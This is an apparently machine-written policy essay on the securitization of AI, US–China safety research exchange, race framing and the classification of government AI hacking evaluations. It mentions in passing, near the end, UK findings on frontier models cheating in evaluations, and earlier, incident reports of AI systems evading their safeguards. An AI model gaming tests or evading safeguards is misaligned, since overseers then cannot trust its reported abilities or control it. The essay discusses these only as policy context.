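# The securitization of AI and the loss of US–China safety research exchange

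## What securitization means and what AI safety researchers exchange

In the study of international relations, securitization is the process in which leaders present an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and an audience accepts this. Scholars have applied the term to migration, epidemics and climate change, and more recently to artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Both governments now treat AI partly as a matter of national security, which affects what scientists in the two countries can tell each other about making it safe.

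Tests of hacking ability are one example. *Cybench* (2024) is an open-source set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text, called the flag. Anyone can download the tasks and run them on a model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a rerun using the version in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection, with 39 tasks, up to three tries at each flag, and results averaged over three separate runs. A laboratory in Beijing could follow the same procedure and check whether its results match.

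It could not do so with the test that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires federal agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold. Secrecy makes the test's tasks much less likely to end up in a model's training data, and it prevents an enemy from learning from them which attacks worry the NSA most. But it also prevents outside scientists from finding the mistakes in the test or learning from it how to build a better one.

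### How an issue becomes a security issue

The theory of securitization comes from the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, where Ole Wæver sketched it in a 1989 working paper. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Baele and Thomson summarize the book's account in a textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*. A "securitizing actor," such as a president, a ministry or a lobby group, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object," such as a state, its citizens or a whole civilization. The declaration is only a "securitizing move." It succeeds when an audience accepts both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures that the speaker wants. Whether the audience accepts them depends a good deal on the speaker's standing and on timing.

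Barack Obama's remarks on Ebola in September 2014 include most of the elements of securitization. He called the epidemic a potential threat to global security, said he had made it a national security priority, and announced a military command center in Liberia under an army general. The army now had a part in fighting the virus, although the virus itself had not changed.

The 1998 book calls the reverse process desecuritization, in which an issue loses its emergency status and goes back to ordinary political negotiation. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought it the better outcome in the long run. For a classified AI test, it would mean something like the NSA handing the test to a civilian standards body, which publishes the method and lets critics argue about it.

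The audience is the least developed part of this account. The book makes the audience's consent a condition of securitization, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016), find that it barely explains who the audience is or how to tell that it has consented. They distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion for the invasion of Iraq but got the agreement he needed from Parliament. For AI, the audience could be legislators, voters, or the AI companies themselves, since the June 2026 order lets developers stay out of the testing scheme. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts US export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as signs that the securitization of AI has succeeded. These are reasonable signs, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka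 caution that policy can change by degrees. A new rule therefore does not show by itself how far anyone has accepted the threat behind it.

Securitization theory was developed around European democracies and is harder to apply to China. Juha Vuori, whose 2008 work Baele and Thomson cite, argued that it still applies there if one adjusts what counts as an audience and as exceptional politics. In a one-party state, a leader presumably has to convince other officials more than voters.

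A government can securitize an issue whether or not the threat is real. Securitization theorists study how people came to treat a danger as a security matter and what they then allowed, while defense analysts assess whether the danger exists and how large it is. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held a ready stock of weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist. A grave danger can also go for years without anyone getting it onto the security agenda. So a person can believe both that the United States has securitized AI and that a stolen frontier model would help an enemy break into hospital computer systems. The case for keeping a given thing secret has to rest on evidence about the danger, which the theory does not provide.

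It does help predict the side effects. The nearest precedent is probably epidemic research, another scientific field that governments have put under security management. Securitizing a disease can raise awareness and free up money. According to Stefan Elbe's work on health, which Baele and Thomson summarize, it also favors national responses over international cooperation and moves the work from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations. The Copenhagen authors concluded more generally that securitization is best avoided. Others disagree, including Rita Floyd, who has proposed criteria under which it would be morally right.

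The main objection to the theory is that its users focus on speeches and overlook routine administration. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the Copenhagen approach a "logic of exception" and distinguishes it from a "logic of routine." The second approach draws mainly on Didier Bigo, who sees security as consisting largely of mundane decisions by bureaucrats and security professionals. For example, governments have used ordinary laws to create waiting zones in airports, although holding people this way seems exceptional. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe similar routines in AI research. Before working with someone in a rival country, academics may have to look up the partner on sanctions lists, consider possible military links, and consult the US list of export-controlled items.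 A compliance office can then advise a professor to drop a co-author without any political speech.

Vuori (2025) defends the speech-centered version in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, arguing that a declaration of threat can change the rights and duties surrounding an issue, and that this change is worth studying apart from any fear the words arouse. Vuori sides with Wæver, who worried that a theory covering every practice would end up describing social life instead of explaining it. Bourbeau finds each camp incomplete, because scholars who look only for dramatic moments miss gradual tightening, while those who look only at routine struggle to explain sudden change. A speech may also start the process and routine then lock it in, or officials may act first and a speech justify their actions afterward. AI seems to need both kinds of attention, because some restrictions are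 dated and signed, such as a classification order, which legally bars people without clearance from seeing information, while others, such as leaving a visa application unanswered, are not.

### Alignment and evaluation

An American and a Chinese official can both promise to cooperate on AI safety and mean different things by it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms occur near one another in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. *Anquan* was the best-connected term in the Chinese texts, and its closest neighbor was "stability." In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" and "reliability." Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments are using the same vocabulary to regulate different things, but word patterns can't prove this, and the American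 texts include a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behavior or weak safeguards. For example, a tester might run the *Cybench* tasks to learn how well a model can hack.

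Alignment and evaluation research are awkward for rivals to share, for different reasons. Training on human feedback, an alignment method, also makes a model perform better. Bucknall and colleagues give it as an example of a capability externality, a gain in power that is a side effect of safety research. A country that shares such a method may be improving its rival's product. The worry with evaluation is more often leakage, because a serious test of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may have to include sensitive facts about those weapons.

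### What each form of exchange carries

When papers and code are open, a stranger in another country can find an error or build on the result without a partner or an invitation. Their omissions are mostly failed approaches and the reasons they failed.

Joint authorship restores some of that. Co-authors see raw results and abandoned drafts, and they argue over what a finding means before either has taken a public position. Both are responsible for the result, which gives it credibility in each country that a foreign paper may lack. Bucknall and colleagues count China as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

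People who travel to study, work or attend a conference take know-how with them that nobody has written down, and evaluating AI models depends on a lot of it. For example, a model attempts hacking tasks through a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act in steps, and the choice of scaffold changes the score. *Cybench* found that a fuller terminal and web search raised the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered those of GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, but a tester who sees a low score still has to judge whether the model lacks the ability or the setup limited it. A paper can list the settings, but testers learn this judgment by working beside someone who has got it wrong before. A visitor who spends a few months in a laboratory picks it up informally.

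Such movement can also build institutions. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recalls that researchers from both countries used to attend the same leading conferences, and credits that contact with early agreement on principles such as meaningful human control. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives no data to support this. Xiao uses the word "securitization" only for American policy.

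Shared test methods make results comparable. Two honest laboratories can report very different scores for the same model if one allows three tries at each task and the other allows ten. A common protocol removes that difference, and laboratories can share it across borders without sharing models or scores or sending staff. Laboratories can also run the tests together, as the American and British AI safety institutes have done. Bucknall and colleagues call this "collaboration", meaning joint work on a shared goal. They use "coordination" for governments endorsing a common aim and then pursuing it separately, and they include the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul. Governments can sign such a statement easily and without sharing any technical methods.

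Private incident reports describe failures that a company or government would never publish. An AI system may have evaded its safeguards, or nearly done so, in a way that embarrasses its developer or would show others how to repeat it. The recipient needs to hear about it soon, and the sender needs to trust the recipient not to exploit it. Xiao lists information on AI failures and accidents among the few things that China and the United States could exchange without first trusting each other in general. That may be optimistic, since a detailed account of a failure also reveals a weakness.

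Diplomats sort talks between countries into tracks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, such as the meeting on AI that the American and Chinese governments held in Geneva in May 2024. Only these talks can bind a state, so officials tend to keep to positions their governments have already approved. Track II talks are between private experts, such as the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who issue joint statements. Participants can propose an idea, drop it later and admit what they don't know, because nobody will hold a government to what they say. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Officials can hear technical arguments directly and ask about them without committing anyone, and the experts learn what a government might actually accept.

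None of these talks is a good substitute for laboratory work. Delegations in Geneva can agree that testing matters, but they are unlikely to work out why a particular model failed a test. Doctoral students at neighboring desks cannot make commitments for a state, but they might well find the reason in an afternoon.

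## How AI came to be described as a national security race

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year American executives were citing Chinese competition in Congress, using race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country must win before another. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, collects many of these statements with their dates. Its writer criticizes the framing and has written a paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who disputes it, so the selection is probably not neutral, but most of the statements are public.

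### Speakers, audiences and requests

Early warnings about Chinese competition in AI came with small requests. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In securitization theory's terms, Zuckerberg was the speaker and the senators, who might regulate him, were the audience. The threat he described was still mostly commercial. A year later Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, asked technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions.

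In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats these controls as the decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI, whereas earlier restrictions had targeted particular companies.

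The best-known request came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass people at every kind of mental task. They wanted the government to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX rating," the Pentagon's top priority mark, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

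All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Its introduction describes Chinese pressure on Taiwan and the Philippines in some detail, but mentions AI only as one of several industries that China wants to dominate, along with batteries and aviation. It does not mention a Chinese AGI program.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is a sensible rule for a military planner, but it means that hardly any evidence about China's actual plans could count against the project. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of such a system, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the risks would need confronting along the way.

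The Trump administration put the word "race" in the title of its AI policy on July 23, 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the full text, as quoted by Asia Times, compares this to the space race. Much of the plan is about removing regulation and building data centers, but it also includes safety work. It lists interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, under innovation, along with building an "AI evaluations ecosystem." It lists government testing of frontier models for national security risks under diplomacy and security, along with export controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan promised support for people who test models and gave an early hint about which officials might end up in charge of testing.

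Some evidence suggests that the audience accepted the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses tied unrestricted AI development to American values and that a number of senators then took up the connection. The senators may already have believed it. Acceptance is also hard to detect because companies often wanted Congress to do nothing, which requires no vote. The distinction between moral support and a formal mandate, which Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka applied to the Iraq war, is not much help here.

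The idea of an AI race with China also interested investors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay for beating China to AGI under tight secrecy. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund, and Transformer puts its assets at over $1.5 billion.

### Who gained from the framing

Several of the people who described AI as a race with China had commercial interests in the field. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon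 deal in 2022. Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners who called for the AGI program, has advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company, and later became an under secretary of state.

Other companies wanted fewer rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds that the race has been used to argue against antitrust and privacy regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and used it to argue for looser copyright rules for training data, among other things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that the major AI companies' submissions had thoroughly adopted the national security framing.

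All this is good evidence of what companies asked for and why, but weaker evidence that the framing got it for them. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI was improving quickly and the military might have bought more anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

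The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, loses sales to US restrictions on exports to China and opposes them. Yet it also uses the language of a race, arguing that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

Many of the speakers seem to have believed what they said. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies securitization theory to the AI companies and accuses them of seeking favorable regulation and public money. But Werner also finds that the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei show a deep conviction that the first to build advanced AI would take everything. Werner agrees with them that a rival with the advantage would be dangerous.

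Some of the officials who shaped the 2022 export controls had a background in catastrophic risk research. Jason Matheny had worked on existential risk at Oxford before joining Schmidt's commission and then the White House. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded two of the think tanks that influenced the policy (it is also Transformer's main funder). So part of the race framing came from people who feared AI and hoped an American lead would leave time to make it safe.

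The security problem the speakers described is real. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Both countries' armed forces want AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* sets out the resulting argument that a government seriously preparing for a war fought with AI weapons should keep its best systems from its opponent, and from third countries where spies or smugglers could get at them. A country can steal a rival's models without racing to AGI, so this argument holds even if the stronger claims about a race are wrong.

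### How China made AI a security matter

China began treating AI as a security matter before talk of an AI race had gone very far in the United States. China's 2017 AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and noted that developed countries were using it to protect their national security. It also called for moving AI technology between civilian and military use. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to set up oversight of AI safety. It put that decision in the national security chapter of a reform document, so any Chinese official who works on AI safety is, on paper at least, working on national security.

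The Chinese documents put less emphasis on reaching AGI first. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint for applying AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, inventions that many countries used without any one country winning. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would presumably require.

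Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes from this kind of evidence that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion with approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, in another passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

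This seems right about the public documents, but they can't show what a secretive government intends. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China behaves "in public." The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Chinese companies have spent much less on it than American ones. The Bank of China has also announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI, a large sum even if most of it goes to factories and software.

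China's leaders worry more openly about depending on foreign technology. In the summer of 2025, the government summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws in its chips, which the company denied. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) predicted bans on the chips in government and defense purchasing, and a harder push for a fully domestic supply. In 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, its third in about a decade. Werner describes the fund as retaliation for American controls, but the first fund came well before the October 2022 controls. Those controls added urgency to an effort China was already making for its own reasons.

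Chinese scholars tend to present the United States as the country that changed its approach to AI. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition. Xiao's earlier essay on distrust dated the shift to official American calls to win the AI race. According to Xiao, many people in China see the security language as a pretext for holding their country back.

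In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao adds the more practical complaint that once officials think of AI as a race, sharing information about risks becomes politically sensitive and each side starts to read the other's precautions as moves against it. This is plausible, and it would apply equally to a Chinese official interpreting an American test program. None of these essays examines the competitive language in China's own 2017 plan.

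### The case against race talk, with or without a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in late 2017, anticipated much of this. It separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of having one. Developers and governments that believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners on safety, whether or not the other side is racing, and they may come to treat an ordinary competitor as an enemy. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that there was competition, noting that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. But they thought AI researchers should take some responsibility for how people described their field, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, made a similar case to a foreign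 policy audience.

Since then, talk of an AI race has become more official and has affected the safety debate in both countries. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Although this is only one remark, it shows a harm that Americans who describe AI as a race seldom consider, since Chinese officials also read their speeches.

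In 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

The prediction about cutting corners is harder to check, because American companies compete fiercely with one another and would be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses each provoke harsher measures. That supports the worry about conflict, but export controls drive this escalation more than speeches do. A Chinese company that can't buy chips has a reason to develop its own, regardless of how people in Washington describe the competition.

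### Whether the talk caused the measures

US officials have used talk of an AI race to justify opposite policies, so the talk alone does not determine policy. Biden's officials used it to justify cutting off chip sales to China, while David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, cited it in support of allowing them, arguing that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack." Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in the same period that it published a plan called "Winning the Race." The administration later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

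The October 2022 export controls are the strongest case that rhetoric influenced policy. Schmidt's commission had recommended tighter controls, and some of the people involved later worked in the White House. No single event that autumn seems to have forced the decision, and ChatGPT was not released until the following month. But the officials' belief that chips matter for weapons could have led to both the speeches and the controls.

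On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some developers to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks later argued that R1 proved the president right. But R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it six months earlier.

The order of June 2026 looks more like a response to an event. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a reversal. The administration had been talking about the race all along, and that talk favored fewer delays. Then in April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. This probably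 explains the order's timing, but it does not explain why the order gave the deciding role to the NSA rather than a civilian agency. Years of hearing about AI as a security contest may have made the NSA seem the natural choice.

Two comparisons would help separate the effects of race framing from those of events. If a measure singles out China even where Chinese and American models pose the same risk, that suggests it follows from race framing, since a response to the danger itself should cover every source. If governments that rarely talk about a race also start classifying their tests after seeing what models like Mythos can do, the American framing probably mattered less than its critics think. Internal memos would be better evidence than either comparison, but most will stay closed for a long time.

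In September 2026, some of the speakers changed their message. Amodei, who had once warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily," said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day in Ireland, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On October 2, after a summit with Xi Jinping that had made some progress, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China and instead announced a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American companies.

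A few weeks is not much time to judge by, and not every company had changed its position. In August Zuckerberg was still calling for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals." But if the framing had depended on Amodei and Altman to keep it going, their change of mind should have weakened it at least a little, and Trump's statements showed no sign of that.

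## How AI test results became classified

President Trump could make AI tests classified in June 2026 without a new law because the United States already had several ways to keep science secret, most of them from the early Cold War. These methods differ in what triggers them and whom they bind.

### What the government can keep secret

The president's power to classify is the broadest. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets authorized officials classify information that the government owns, produced or controls. They can therefore classify what they learn by testing a company's model, but generally not what the company learns by testing it independently and at its own expense. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and officials must be able to describe the damage its release would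 do. They may not classify information merely to avoid embarrassment. The order binds federal employees, contractors and anyone else who accepts a clearance.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is stricter. It covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material that goes into them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official marks it. The government has long held that this includes ideas private citizens work out for themselves. The act matters for AI when a tester checks whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers may be secret whatever the White House decides about other tests. Congress has passed no comparable law for hacking or biology.

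The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone files for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies, and if one of them objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. It binds even private inventors who took no government money. Several thousand secrecy orders are in force at any time. AI laboratories don't patent test scores, and they can mostly avoid the act by not seeking patents for their other work.

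The fundamental research exclusion gives university research some protection from these restrictions. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American campuses. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982 that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for little of it. The panel recommended controls only where a technology was moving quickly from basic science into use, had direct military applications, would help the Soviets soon, and was not available from countries with looser controls.

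Reagan turned much of this into policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and requires an agency that wants to keep federally funded research secret to classify it. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so it doesn't include a company's confidential work on its own products. The directive binds agencies, but a later president could withdraw it. Export rules also exempt fundamental research, an exemption that matters most for foreign researchers working in the United States.

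Frontier AI meets the Corson panel's first three conditions fairly well. It meets the last one less well because Chinese companies also release capable models, although the best American models are still well ahead at hacking.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop private researchers from publishing. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. People who accept a clearance give up much of this protection. In 1980 the Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over the earnings from a book he published without the agency's review.

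The hardest case came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, by a writer who had no security clearance. A federal judge blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

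AI has no similar statute, so a university group that tests a public model with its own money can almost certainly publish the score. Its practical problem is access, because the developer decides who may test an unreleased model, or a released one with its safeguards off, and can demand confidentiality by contract.

### From a safety institute to a classified benchmark

The government's civilian testers were fairly open at first. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the country's measurement standards. According to EA Crux Project, a wiki, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June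 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recounts that people expected the center to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had published only a few, including reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, on several DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. There may be others, but CAISI seems to have kept at least three quarters of its results from the public before anyone told it to stop publishing. The likely reason is commercial confidentiality, since it was testing unreleased products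 at their makers' invitation.

The same announcement, made a month before Trump's order, covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified environments. Developers often gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took the announcement down without explanation, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* had already recorded the main terms.

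The White House was by then worried about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. The model could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this greatly reduces the time hackers need to launch an attack. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

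Trump nearly signed an order on May 21 but scrapped it because he thought it might hinder America's lead. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's early access to a model from as much as 90 days to 30, the only significant change CIO Dive found.

The signed order contains less about secrecy than the news coverage suggested. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the classified benchmark, and requires them to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The benchmark covers only hacking, not whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. The order does not mention CAISI, although the agencies must consult the head of NIST. It does not tell anyone to stop publishing, and it rules out mandatory licensing. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role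 Over Frontier Models* (2026), one security executive said that a president could not compel companies to submit models without Congress anyway.

The instruction to stop publishing apparently came separately. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, giving the public access to a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

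Republican senator Ted Budd objected on June 26. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible," because open findings help other researchers and CAISI's reports had warned businesses about Chinese models. He also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments, but the order reserves for the director only the decision on which models count as "covered frontier models" and leaves sharing to the agencies jointly. The NSA will probably have a large say in both.

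### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks, at least about Chinese models. On July 17 it released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from a Beijing company. On July 23 it and UK AISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model. NIST's list of releases also includes one on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It includes no new report devoted to an American model.

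This makes one widely read account too sweeping. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research." The story's account of the center's weakness is better supported. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days in April and the next after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence." Its mission is now to lead "unclassified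 evaluations" of national security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

CAISI may publish results only on Chinese models because of differences in access. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and test it without permission, while American developers share unreleased models with CAISI under confidentiality agreements. Publishing only on Chinese models also fits the race framing, in which a test is partly a way to track which country is ahead.

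Britain is a better comparison because its government saw the same danger. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability on April 13 and was still releasing test findings in July, including some on how frontier models cheat in evaluations. The alarm over Mythos therefore did not by itself force governments to stop publishing test results. However, Britain has no national lead in building these models to protect, and its institute may also keep its most sensitive results private.

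The rules for the American review are still secret. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it had released neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority the government has for it (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*).

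The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out, which the AI critic Gary Marcus posted online. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) writes that he could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

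Classification explains only part of the secrecy. The White House argued that some tests may involve classified information, but it also defended withholding the rest. "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them," it told reporters, according to TechRadar. The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal deliberations and trade secrets as well as classified material, so an agency can keep a good deal of information from the public without classifying it.

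### One score in the open and classified systems

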